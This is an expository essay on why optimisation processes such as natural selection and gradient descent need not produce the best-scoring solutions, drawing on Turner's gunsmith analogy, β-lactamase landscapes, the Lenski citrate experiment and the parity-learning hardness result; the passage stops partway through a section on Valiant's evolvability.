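# Why an optimisation process need not produce the solutions that score best on its objective

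## What would score well and what gets produced

An optimisation process changes or filters candidate solutions according to how well they score on some objective. Natural selection and neural network training are both examples. Such a process can only reward solutions it has produced, so the solution that would score best may never be rewarded. People who know little about a process beyond its objective often predict its outcome by asking which solution would score best, and their prediction can be wrong even if they are right about the scores.

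In the standard illustration, a gunsmith knows the basics of natural selection but no other biology, and he has seen few animals. He reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous fitness advantage over wolves without them, so wolves will develop sniper rifles given enough time.

The gunsmith example comes from Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout. He gave it in the discussion under *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (19 December 2022), a post by the researcher Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC). The post summarised and criticised shard theory, a programme that Pope, Turner and colleagues had been setting out since July in *Shard Theory* (2022). On that theory, training builds up many separate influences on an AI's decisions, each triggered by particular contexts. Chan considered it fairly uncontroversial that developers who select agents hard enough for doing well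 by some criterion will end up with agents that care about something like that criterion. Turner disputed this, and used the gunsmith as part of his answer.

Turner agreed with the gunsmith that rifles would raise a wolf's fitness, but denied that any path of mutations leads from today's wolves to wolves with rifles. To predict what wolves will evolve, the gunsmith would need to know which mutations are available to an animal with a given genotype, and perhaps also how chromosomes exchange material, how guns work and what surroundings wolves live in. Turner objected to people using selection arguments (arguments that a process will produce something because it would score well) to avoid learning such details. He thought these arguments could be repaired, but only by supplying the details they were meant to make unnecessary.

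Turner himself called the analogy inexact, and it doesn't establish anything about AI systems on its own. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI and evolution, one speaker objects that biological evolution is not the same as machine-learning training, and that aligning AI will take close familiarity with how AI works. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about AI from the history of life, but it doesn't count against Turner, because he was asking for the same familiarity. The wolf example shows only that an argument of this form can have a true premise and a false conclusion, so such an argument needs another premise.

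### Three optimisation processes

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, partly for heritable reasons. Mutation alters genes, and sexual reproduction shuffles them. Organisms whose inherited traits lead them to leave more offspring, which is roughly what biologists mean by higher fitness, pass those traits to a larger share of the next generation. This process depends on useful differences turning up. Darwin wrote that beneficial variations will be preserved when they "happen to arise", and a contributor to *Darwin and Modern Science* singled out those three words as the significant ones. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries made the same point at the end of a book based on his 1904 lectures, writing that natural selection may explain why the fittest survive but cannot explain their arrival. *Whence “Arrival of the Fittest”?*, from the National Center for Science Education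 (NCSE), discusses this remark.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. A network computes outputs from inputs by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out mostly random. The training program runs the network on examples and calculates a loss, a number that is higher the worse the outputs are. It then calculates the gradient, which records for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and it shifts all the parameters a small way in the direction that lowers the loss:

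θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. The program repeats this update many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small sample of examples at each step, which takes less computation but adds noise. Basic gradient descent holds one network at a time rather than a population of rivals, and the gradient describes only how the loss changes close to that network's current parameters. A far better network at a distant setting of the parameters therefore has no effect on the next step.

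In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, such as moves in a game, and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In the simplest methods, each adjustment is a gradient step on the probability of the action taken, scaled by the reward that followed, so actions the policy never takes contribute nothing. The system therefore has to try actions whose value it does not yet know, which researchers call exploration. A large reward that requires a long and exact sequence of moves may never affect training, because the system may never reach it.

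### The two claims, stated formally

Let s be a solution, such as a genome, a setting of a network's parameters or a policy. The objective gives each solution a score, M(s). "This solution would score well" means that M(s) is high. Anyone who can evaluate the objective can check this claim without knowing how the optimisation process produces solutions.

"This process will produce this solution" needs more. Three things have to be specified: where the process starts, s₀; how it makes variants out of what it already has, V; and how long it may run, its budget T. The scores come in through the rule by which the process keeps some variants and drops others. With that rule fixed as well, there is a definite probability that the process ends at s:

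P(s) = Pr(the process ends at s, given s₀, V and T)

These probabilities add up to 1 over all solutions and make up the outcome distribution. The second claim is that P(s) is high.

The definition of M does not include a starting point, a way of making variants, or a budget. Changing any of these may change P completely without changing any score. A high M(s) therefore does not imply a high P(s), and P(s) can be zero even for the best solution.

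Natural selection fits this notation imperfectly. In a population, s has to mean the type that becomes common, and the scores change while the process runs because fitness depends on surroundings that include other organisms. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* points out that developers who train a system to classify pictures hold the criterion constant, and concludes that, to the extent that the analogy with evolution holds, AI systems should be much more likely than organisms to do what they were selected for. A constant criterion removes one source of trouble but not the gap between M and P, which appears in very small cases where the scores never change.

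### A three-bit example

Suppose a design consists of three bits, so there are eight possible designs. The process flips a random bit and keeps the change only if the score improves. It stops when no single flip would improve the score. Design 111 scores 10, design 100 scores 3, design 000 scores 2, and the other five score 1.

The process starts at 000, which scores 2. Changing the second or third bit gives a design that scores 1, which the process rejects. Changing the first bit gives 100, which scores 3, and the process keeps it. The designs one change away from 100 are 000, 110 and 101, which score 2, 1 and 1, so the process stops at 100. P(100) is therefore 1 and P(111) is 0, although M(100) is 3 and M(111), the highest score available, is 10.

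Now start at 011, which scores only 1. Its neighbours are 001, 010 and 111, and the last of these is the only improvement, so the process goes straight to the best design. The full set of starts looks like this:

| Start | Score | Single changes that improve it | Where the process ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | none | 100 |
| 010 | 1 | 000 | 100 |
| 001 | 1 | 000 | 100 |
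| 110 | 1 | 100 or 111 | 100 or 111, with equal chance |
| 101 | 1 | 100 or 111 | 100 or 111, with equal chance |
| 011 | 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 111 | 10 | none | 111 |

If the starting point is random, the process ends at the mediocre design, 100, five times in eight and at 111 three times in eight.

Raising the score of 111 from 10 to ten million would not change the last column of the table, because a process that starts at 000 never compares 111 with anything. The gunsmith overlooks this when he rests his case on how large a rifle's advantage would be.

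The way the process makes variants does affect what it produces. Suppose the start and the scores stay the same, but each attempt can change either one bit or two, with all six possible changes equally likely. The process still moves first from 000 to 100, but it can then flip the last two bits together and reach 111. The probability of reaching 111, which was zero before, now depends on the budget. It is about 3% after two attempts, 52% after ten and 97% after thirty.

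Goodhart's law warns that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. It concerns a badly chosen M, where the process produces a high-scoring solution that nobody wanted. The gap between M(s) and P(s) exists even when the metric is exactly right. For example, a designer may really value 111 at 10, but the process still stops at 100.

### What a high scorer needs in order to be produced

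Several things have to go right before a process delivers a solution that scores well.

1. The process can represent it. Some arrangement of genes, or some setting of a network's parameters, has to amount to the solution. Three bits are enough for all eight designs above. It is far from clear that any wolf genome amounts to a machined steel barrel.

2. The process tries it. At some point a candidate with the feature has to exist. Turner allows a short cut here: if a trait already varies in the population, a forecaster need not know the mechanism behind it, because the variation shows that there is one. Wolves differ in how fast they run. They do not differ in how much rifle they have.

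3. A path leads to it. A process that moves in small steps needs a chain of intermediates, and it has to accept every one. The sequence 000, 100, 110, 111 consists of single changes, but the process refuses the step from 100 to 110 because the score falls. For the wolf, a barrel with no trigger is dead weight, and so is a trigger that no paw can pull.

4. The signal favours it. Only the score that the process registers can affect what it keeps. Turner compares this to hiring a dogsitter. The owner can turn away a candidate who steals during the interview, but cannot observe what the candidate will do alone in the house, and so selects against the second kind of theft only as far as it goes together with the first. SGD is in the same position towards a network's behaviour in situations that training does not include.

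5. The process retains it. A wolf with a useful mutation may drown before it breeds, and later training can overwrite something that a network has learned. The three-bit process never loses an improvement, which makes it kinder than most real ones.

6. It wins against rivals with similar scores. Where several solutions do equally well on everything the process measures, something other than the score decides between them, and Turner noted that a great many criteria fit the same history of feedback. Even a large difference in score may fail to decide the matter: from 110 the three-bit process takes whichever improvement comes up first.

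These conditions overlap. A missing path, for instance, is often why a process never tries a design. It can also be hard to tell from an outcome which condition failed. The Mindscape podcast episode *Richard Dawkins on Flight and Other Evolutionary Achievements* discusses why animals flap, glide and float through the air but none has a jet engine. Weak selection pressure is a poor explanation, since flying evidently helps animals survive and reproduce. Perhaps no living tissue could withstand the heat, or perhaps the early stages of a jet engine would be useless to a bird. Knowing that a jet-powered bird would be fast doesn't help us decide between these explanations.

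Biologists argued about this long before AI researchers did. In "Constraints on Perfection", a chapter of *The Extended Phenotype*, the zoologist Richard Dawkins gives reasons for students of adaptation to be cautious, including a shortage of genetic variation and the fact that selection modifies existing structures without foresight. He still thought that careful reasoning from function could suggest which physiological hypotheses to test first, although only experiment could reveal the mechanism. LawrenceC made a similarly modest claim at one point in the exchange with Turner, that selecting for a criterion is a reason to consider the hypothesis that an AI will exploit it. Turner agreed that people should at least consider this hypothesis, though not as much as they had done. Both sides therefore treat a high M(s) as a reason to investigate P(s).

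The opposite mistake is to conclude that no process will produce a design because the design is rare. In *counting arguments and ai*, segyges examines the creationist version, in which a protein is as unlikely to assemble itself as a tornado is to assemble a Boeing 747, with odds such as one in 10^150. Such arguments assume that evolution draws designs at random. Suppose strings of 500 bits are scored by their number of ones. Only one of the roughly 3 × 10^150 possible strings has the highest score. A process that starts from all zeros, flips one random bit at a time and keeps only improvements will reach that string after about 3,400 attempts on average, because every step towards it raises the score.

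## What natural selection can act on and where it can go

In the 500-bit example, some single flip always improves the string, and the process never loses an improvement. Neither is guaranteed in living populations. Biologists have good formulas for how quickly a fitter variant spreads, but those formulas apply only to variants that already exist.

### The arithmetic of selection

Let p be the share of a population that carries some variant, w the average number of offspring a carrier leaves, and mean w the average for the whole population. If offspring inherit the variant, its share in the next generation is

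p′ = p × w / (mean w)

Suppose one organism in a million carries the variant, and carriers leave twice as many offspring as non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then doubles every generation. Carriers make up only 0.1% of the population after ten generations, 51% after twenty, and 99.9% after thirty. If their advantage is 1% instead, they take about 1,400 generations to reach half the population. But if no organism carries the variant at the start, as with the gunsmith's wolves, then p is 0 and so is p′, however large w is.

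The formula also leaves out chance. *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) uses a standard model that draws each generation's parents at random, with probability proportional to fitness. In a large population, the line of a single new mutant then has about a 20% chance of dying out even if the mutant is twice as fit as everyone else. If its advantage is 1%, the chance is about 98%. Most improvements of ordinary size therefore vanish soon after they arise, and the same improvement may have to arise many times before it persists.

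Breeders use a second formula, for traits such as weight that vary by degrees:

R = h²S

Here S is the amount by which the chosen parents' average exceeds the average of their generation, and R is the amount by which the next generation's average rises. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on in a simple additive way. If mice average 20 grams and a breeder mates only mice averaging 25 grams, S is 5. If h² is 0.4, R is 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the next generation averages 22 grams. If the mice are genetically identical and some are heavier only because they ate more, h² is 0 and the next generation averages 20 grams again. Mating only mice averaging 30 grams would not change this, because R would be 0 × 10 = 0.

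A trait can depend on genes and still have a heritability of zero. Genes build a mouse's four legs, but most mice with three legs have had accidents, so a breeder has almost no genetic variation in leg number to select on. Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. Mutation has to supply more, and neither formula specifies which mutations will occur.

### Paths through a fitness landscape

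Biologists often picture the possible genotypes as a fitness landscape, an idea that goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. Each genotype is a point whose height is its fitness, and its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away. A population in which mutations are rare moves mostly uphill. A genotype fitter than all its neighbours is a peak, and the lower ground between peaks is a valley. In the three-bit example, 100 is a low peak, 111 is a high one, and the designs scoring 1 form a valley between them.

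Valleys arise because a mutation's effect can depend on which other mutations are present, a dependence geneticists call epistasis. The National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) explains that without epistasis, protein engineers could improve any protein by adding one helpful mutation after another. When mutations interact, an uphill step may become available only after several sideways or downhill ones. A population can jump a narrow valley if two mutations happen together, but if each occurs once in a billion births, both will occur together in only about one in a billion billion. A population can also cross if some carriers of only the first mutation, though less fit, survive long enough to acquire the second.

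Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, measured every point of one small landscape. They took a bacterial gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin and related antibiotics, and five mutations that together make it far more effective against a newer drug, cefotaxime. They built all 32 combinations of the five, put them into the bacterium *E. coli*, and found the lowest concentration of the drug that stopped growth. This was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre for the original gene and 4,100 for the gene with all five mutations. (The paper gives the joint gain as a factor of about 100,000, though these two measurements imply about 47,000.)

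Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. Weinreich and colleagues counted an order as open to selection only if each mutation raised resistance when added to the ones before it. Eighteen orders met this test. Of the 102 that failed, 72 failed at the first step, because they begin with one of the three mutations that do not raise resistance on their own in the original gene.

Whether selection favours a mutation can depend on which mutations came before it. The mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime, but also less stable and more prone to clump. M182T makes the enzyme more stable. It does not increase resistance in the original enzyme, but once G238S is present, it raises the resistance figure from 1.4 to 32. Selection can therefore favour M182T only after G238S.

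The 18 open orders were not equally likely either. Weinreich and colleagues calculated that half of all evolutionary runs would follow just two to four of them, depending on whether mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread. They concluded that a rerun of protein evolution might be surprisingly repetitive.

This result limits the order in which the mutations can spread, but not where the population ends up. Every combination short of the full five has at least one mutation that improves it, so the landscape has a single peak and a population cannot get stuck below it. The scores alone would therefore have been enough to predict the outcome. The figure of 102 closed orders also depends on the model, which covers only these five mutations and assumes that each one spreads before the next arises. Later researchers relaxed these assumptions. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*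 extended the analysis to neutral changes and to two changes at once. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* drew attention to detours, in which a protein acquires a mutation and later loses or replaces it. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* describes a computer search that found chains of plausible intermediates between two β-lactamases differing at 163 positions. The intermediates only had to keep working, not improve at each step, and a model estimated their fitness without laboratory tests.

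Other measured landscapes do contain traps. *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance* concerns a gene whose mutations can make malaria parasites resistant to a drug. In 100,000 simulated runs on each of 750 landscapes, 7% of runs ended at a combination of two mutations that ranked only fifth for resistance. Another 88% ended at a combination of three mutations, and 5% at one of five. The researchers could not distinguish these last two combinations by resistance, but the available paths made one almost eighteen times as likely as the other.

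### Citrate and the effect of history

Weinreich and colleagues began every path at the same gene. An experiment that Richard Lenski's laboratory started in 1988 best shows what a different starting point can do. The laboratory founded twelve identical populations of *E. coli*, which have since lived on a small daily ration of glucose. Their medium also contains a great deal of citrate, which keeps iron available to the cells. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) gives the concentrations as 139 micromoles of glucose per litre and 1,700 of citrate. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell, but it cannot bring citrate in from outside when oxygen is present. Every flask therefore held a large supply of unused food from the first day.

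Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that one of the twelve populations had evolved to use citrate. The first citrate users appeared shortly before generation 31,500 and grew poorly on it. Soon after generation 33,000, cells that grew much better on citrate became the majority, and the population expanded several-fold. In January 2003 the flask became so cloudy that the laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the culture and restarted the population from a frozen sample. A few weeks later the flask turned cloudy again.

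The long wait had two possible explanations. The ability might require one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might depend on earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, so Blount and colleagues could rerun evolution from different points in the population's past. If the first explanation were right, bacteria from early and late samples should be equally likely to evolve the ability.

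No citrate user appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Clones from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often, and Blount and colleagues inferred that at least one mutation that made citrate use more likely to evolve had arisen by generation 20,000. The ancestor might still have been able to evolve citrate use, because a rate of one in ten trillion cells would produce no citrate users in a sample of that size about four times in ten. But the difference between earlier and later clones does show that the probability of reaching a solution can depend heavily on the starting point, since citrate was equally plentiful for all of them.

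Blount's later work on the genomes explained the final step. *E. coli* already had a gene for a citrate transporter, but the gene was inactive in the presence of oxygen. A duplication placed a copy of it beside DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. Further copies then improved the bacteria's initially weak ability to use citrate. Three lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before this change, and all three contained bacteria capable of making it, though the lineages differed in how readily they did so. Blount took this to mean that several earlier mutations had prepared the bacteria for the final step.

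Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that, after thirty years of the experiment, still only one population used citrate. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the impression this gives that the ability is hard to evolve. Their group had earlier selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate and obtained citrate users much sooner. If they are right, the ability was hard to evolve under Lenski's daily routine and much easier under theirs. The replays still show an effect of history within Lenski's conditions, but the long wait does not show that the bacterium is inherently slow to evolve citrate use.

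History can also affect which of several good solutions a lineage finds. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, compare the woodpecker with the aye-aye, a primate. Both find grubs in dead wood, dig down to them and pull them out. The woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye its fingers, because primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers.

### Common improvements and rare ones

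Even from a single starting point, mutation produces some improvements much more often than others. Schaper and Louis studied this with RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letter that folds into a shape. Software can predict the main features of the shape from the sequence of letters. The 1.1 trillion or so possible sequences of 20 letters fold into only 11,219 shapes, and most sequences fold into a small minority of those shapes.

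Suppose a population has N members, each with a sequence of L letters, and each letter mutates with probability μ per generation. Let φ be the probability that a random mutation from the present shape produces some particular new shape. About NLμφ members with the new shape then arise in each generation. The time by which it has an even chance of having appeared at least once is

T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

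Under this formula, doubling φ halves the wait, but the new shape's fitness has no effect on it. The formula works best for large and varied populations. In more uniform ones the wait is longer but still inversely proportional to φ.

In one simulation, Schaper and Louis held a population of 100 at one common shape for two billion generations and recorded which other shapes turned up. The most frequent took about a thousand generations to appear. By the end, more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced had not appeared, and they estimated that finding all of them would take over ten trillion generations.

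They then compared two shapes that were both fitter than the starting one, using 12-letter sequences and a population of 1,000. A random mutation was about 45 times as likely to produce the common shape as the rare one (φ was 0.067 against 0.0015). The common shape had a fitness advantage of 0.2%, while the rare shape's advantage ranged from 0.2% upwards across runs. The common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter. No single mutation led from the common shape to the rare one, so a population that had settled on the common shape was on a separate fitness peak.

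When mutants are rare, a new mutant's chance of taking over is approximately proportional to its fitness advantage. By a rough calculation, the rare shape would therefore need an advantage about 45 times the common shape's to compensate for its rarity and take over first in half of cases. The true figure is somewhat higher, because in a uniform population the common shape tends to arise several times in quick succession, which gives it repeated chances to spread. Higher mutation rates help the rare shape to appear, but they also create another problem.

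The researchers assigned the fitnesses in these simulations, so the results show what can happen rather than how often it does. There is some support from nature. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that random sampling of sequences, with no allowance for natural selection, predicts remarkably well how often different RNA shapes occur in living things. This is surprising, since an RNA molecule's shape usually matters to its function. Selection may still have acted on these molecules throughout, provided it acted mostly on shapes that mutation produced often.

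### High scorers that do not last

Even after a fitter type has spread, mutation can reverse its spread. Suppose type A leaves 2 offspring and type B leaves 1.5, and each offspring carries on average U new mutations. Each mutation is lethal with probability 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B. The average number of surviving offspring is 2e^(−0.9U) for A and 1.5e^(−0.4U) for B.

| New mutations per offspring (U) | Surviving offspring of A | Surviving offspring of B | Type that gains ground |
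|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 1.44 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.23 | A |
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.01 | B |

Genotype A occupies a tall, narrow peak on the fitness landscape, so most mutations move its offspring off the peak, while genotype B occupies a lower but broader one. B outcompetes A when the mutation rate, U, exceeds about 0.58. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2001 with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes how they produced pairs of programs from a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one, and made the members of each pair compete at a series of mutation rates. The program adapted to the low rate was fitter, but as the mutation rate rose, the other program came to win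 every time.

"Fitter" here means reproducing faster in the absence of mutation. B is the fitter type in the last row of the table if fitness is measured by the number of offspring that survive to reproduce. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, accordingly treat the effect as connected with natural selection rather than opposed to it. The example is therefore partly a matter of choosing the right score, but it still misleads anyone who measures how well a design performs without checking what happens to imperfect copies of it.

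Populations on flat peaks beat those on steep ones only if the mutation rate is high enough, and how high depends on the two types. In the simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, the steep type won every pairing but one, and in that one it was already close to the mutation rate at which it would break down. In a high-mutation experiment described in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, by contrast, the proportion of lethal mutations fell over time, as expected if flatter regions have the advantage.

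Mutation rates also evolve, but not always to the level that is best for a lineage in the long run. According to *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, on fitness landscapes with many peaks the rate typically settles at a low value, below the best rate for long-term adaptation. Most mutations that affect fitness are immediately harmful, while the rare combination that leads to a higher peak helps only much later. A lineage that lowers its mutation rate therefore benefits immediately, and lineages with higher rates may die out before their long-term advantage appears.

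### Peaks that are too far away

A population can run out of time before it reaches the top of an uphill path, even if the right mutations arise and none are lost. Suppose, again with three-bit designs, that 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110 score 1 to 5 in that order, and the other three designs score 0. A process that starts at 000 and flips one bit at a time has only one improvement available at each step, so it passes through all five designs in order. It takes four steps to reach 110, although 110 differs from 000 in only two bits.

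The path can grow very quickly as bits are added. A path with two more bits in every design consists of the old list with 00 in front of each entry, then the old list's last entry with 01 in front, then the old list in reverse with 11 in front of each entry. The new list is slightly more than twice as long, still has no single-flip short cut, and still ends only two bits away from where it begins. With 99 bits the walk takes about 1.7 quadrillion steps. At one improvement every twenty minutes, a population would need 64 billion years, several times the age of the universe. Flipping two bits at once would provide a short cut in this case, but for any fixed number of simultaneous flips, mathematicians can build a similar path that has no such short cut.

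In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev called a fitness landscape hard if reaching even a local peak takes an infeasible amount of time. Some hard landscapes have only one peak, and a short uphill route leads to it from every genotype. Selection can still follow a much longer route, because a step that raises fitness need not shorten the remaining route. For hard landscapes with several peaks, Kaznatcheev argued from standard assumptions in computer science that no evolutionary process could find a local peak quickly.

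In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how long a population takes to find a sequence with a new biological function. They showed that on many fitness landscapes the expected time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when selection favours movement towards the target over a broad region. Each added letter multiplies the expected time, so a faster mutation rate or a larger population soon stops being enough.

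These results show that hard landscapes are possible. How common they are in nature is an open question, as Kaznatcheev acknowledged. Evolution can continue on such landscapes. A population on the 99-bit path improves at every step and may be very well adapted by ordinary standards, but it would not reach the top while there were people to observe it.

### The dispute over adaptationism

Decades before most of these experiments, biologists argued publicly about whether one can infer what evolves from what would be beneficial. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked what they called the adaptationist programme, which they thought had dominated evolutionary thought in England and the United States for forty years. They wrote that its practitioners divide an organism into separate traits, propose an adaptive story for each, and explain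 any trait that looks less than optimal as a trade-off with some other need, so that the imperfection also counts as adaptation.

The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Anyone who puts a dome on arches gets these spaces, whether or not they have a use for them. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so neatly that the spaces look as if they were designed for the mosaics. A trait may likewise be a by-product of how an organism develops, or an inheritance from its ancestors, even if it now does something useful. Gould later explained in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the paper argued against the belief that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, and was never meant to deny natural selection itself, which he said "obviously happens".

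Defenders of optimality models replied that a good model states its constraints. John Maynard Smith had made this case in 1978 in *Optimization Theory in Evolution*, where he wrote that biologists who test such a model take it as a working assumption that nature optimises, and test whether they have correctly identified the options open to the animal, what limits those options, and how each one affects the animal's offspring.

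In a simple model of egg-laying, a pair of birds lays n eggs, and each chick's chance of surviving is 1 − 0.1n because the parents can gather only so much food. The expected number of survivors is n(1 − 0.1n). This is 2.4 for four eggs, 2.5 for five and 2.4 for six, so the model predicts five. Birds that raised twenty healthy chicks would leave far more descendants, but in the model no parents can feed that many. If biologists find that the birds really lay four, they may suspect that the model omits a harmful effect of laying eggs. Perhaps each egg weakens the parents, so that they raise an average of 0.2 fewer chicks in the future. The totals then become 1.5 for three eggs, 1.6 for four and 1.5 for five, so the model predicts four.

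Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies to that last move. A biologist who is free to invent costs can make any number of eggs optimal, so the defence depends on evidence for the cost. Biologists can add eggs to some nests, remove them from others, and record how the parents fare the following year. If the cost turns out to be 0.2 per egg, the model has passed a test it could have failed. If there is no such cost, they must look for another explanation. One possibility is that the birds have no heritable variation in clutch size, in which case h² is 0 and selection cannot raise it from four eggs to five.

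## Good neural networks that gradient descent does not find

The gradient gives a direction in which the loss falls, so gradient descent does not have to wait for a useful mutation, as natural selection does. It is therefore much better than blind variation at finding improvements, and large networks usually reach a low training loss. But it can still miss a network that the architecture can represent and that scores perfectly. Sometimes the gradient contains almost no information about where that network lies. In other cases, training comes very close to a perfect network, and further updates then move the weights away from it.

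### The parity task

In the parity task, a learner sees random strings of d bits with their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings. The labels depend on a fixed set of positions that the learner isn't told. A string is "odd" if it has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and "even" otherwise. If the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth, then 1011 is odd and 1110 is even.

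A small network can compute without error whether the number of 1s in the hidden positions is even or odd. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes one with a single hidden layer and about one and a half hidden units for each input bit. Every hidden unit receives c, the number of 1s in the hidden positions, subtracts a threshold from it, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. For each even number m, three units have the thresholds m − ½, m and m + ½, and the network combines their outputs with the weights 1, −2 and 1. This weighted sum is ½ when c equals m and 0 when c is any other whole number, so adding the sums for every m gives ½ when c is even and 0 when it is odd.

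Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then trained networks with ten hidden units per input bit, more than enough, on randomly chosen subsets of positions. The networks were less accurate after a fixed number of training steps when the strings were longer. At around 30 bits, they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The task is difficult because a nearly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the hidden positions are the first fifteen and a learner guesses the first fourteen. Its predictions are wrong whenever the fifteenth bit is 1, which is half the time. Any two different subsets of positions produce labels that agree on exactly half of all strings. In the earlier 500-bit example, every correct bit raised the score, but in a 500-bit parity task, a guess that is right about 499 positions and wrong about one still scores 50%.

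### What the gradient contains

A network need not work by guessing subsets, so the argument has to cover the gradient itself. Let h(x) be the correct label of string x, written as +1 or −1, and let p(x) be the network's output. With a squared loss,

L = average of ½(p(x) − h(x))²

Let g(x) list how much the output would change if each parameter moved slightly. Then the gradient is

∇L = average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

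The average of p(x)g(x) is the same whichever positions are in the hidden subset, so the gradient depends on that subset only through the average of h(x)g(x). This second average measures how strongly the correct labels correlate with the network's sensitivity to each parameter.

There are 2^d possible subsets, and so 2^d possible versions of h. Any two versions agree on half of all strings, so the correlation between them is zero. They behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of an arrow's components along perpendicular axes add up to at most the square of its length. In the same way, for each parameter, the squared correlations with all 2^d versions of h add up to at most the average of that parameter's squared sensitivity. The average squared correlation is therefore at most this amount divided by 2^d. Adding up over all the parameters gives the theorem that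 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved:

variance of the gradient across subsets ≤ G²/2^d

Here G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of g(x). The part of the gradient that depends on the subset is therefore typically at most G/2^(d/2) in size. That is about G/33,000 for 30 bits and about G/10^15 for 100 bits.

Sampling noise in SGD makes this worse, because the error in a gradient averaged over B examples shrinks only as 1/√B. By a rough calculation, for strings of d bits, B would have to be about 2^d before the error was as small as the useful part of the gradient. For 30 bits, this is about a billion examples, roughly as many as there are different strings.

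The theorem holds for any architecture, including deeper or wider networks. The trouble is that the landscape is nearly flat, not that it has a local peak like the one in the three-bit example. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that a tree-shaped model that can compute parity has no misleading local minima of the type the paper covers. A downhill path exists even when the model has half learned the task. Yet gradient descent cannot learn the class of parity functions in a feasible number of steps.

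The argument depends on the learner not knowing the subset, because anyone who knows the positions in advance can design a network that makes the problem easy. The theorem also concerns gradients averaged over all strings. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the theorem does not prove that SGD can never learn parity, because the right algorithm could reconstruct the subset from the gradients on individual examples.

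The examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position is in the subset and 0 otherwise, and define s₂ and s₃ similarly. If 110 is labelled odd, then s₁ + s₂ must be odd. If 011 is labelled odd, then s₂ + s₃ must be odd, and if 001 is labelled even, then s₃ must be 0. So s₂ is 1 and s₁ is 0, which means the subset contains only the second position. A computer can solve such equations quickly even for long strings, provided that all the labels are correct. The network is large enough to represent the solution, but ordinary training does not carry out this calculation.

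### Which functions evolution can learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which mechanisms natural selection could produce with realistic populations in realistic amounts of time. In his model, an organism faces n conditions, each either present or absent, and for every combination x there is an ideal response f(x), either +1 or −1. A circuit whose response is r(x) has the performance

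Perf = average of f(x)r(x)

A circuit's performance is 1 if it always gives the ideal response and 0 if it does so half the time. In each generation, the process tries a limited number of mutant circuits and estimates each one's performance from a limited number of experiences. If some mutants are clearly better than the current circuit, the process adopts one of them. Otherwise it adopts a circuit that performs about as well as the current one, which may be the current circuit itself.

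Valiant called a class of ideal functions evolvable if this process succeeds for every function in the class from every starting circuit. The process succeeds if, for any small number ε, it reaches a performance above 1 − ε with a probability above 1 − ε. The numbers of mutants, experiences and generations may grow only polynomially with n and 1/ε, for example as n² but not as 2^n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

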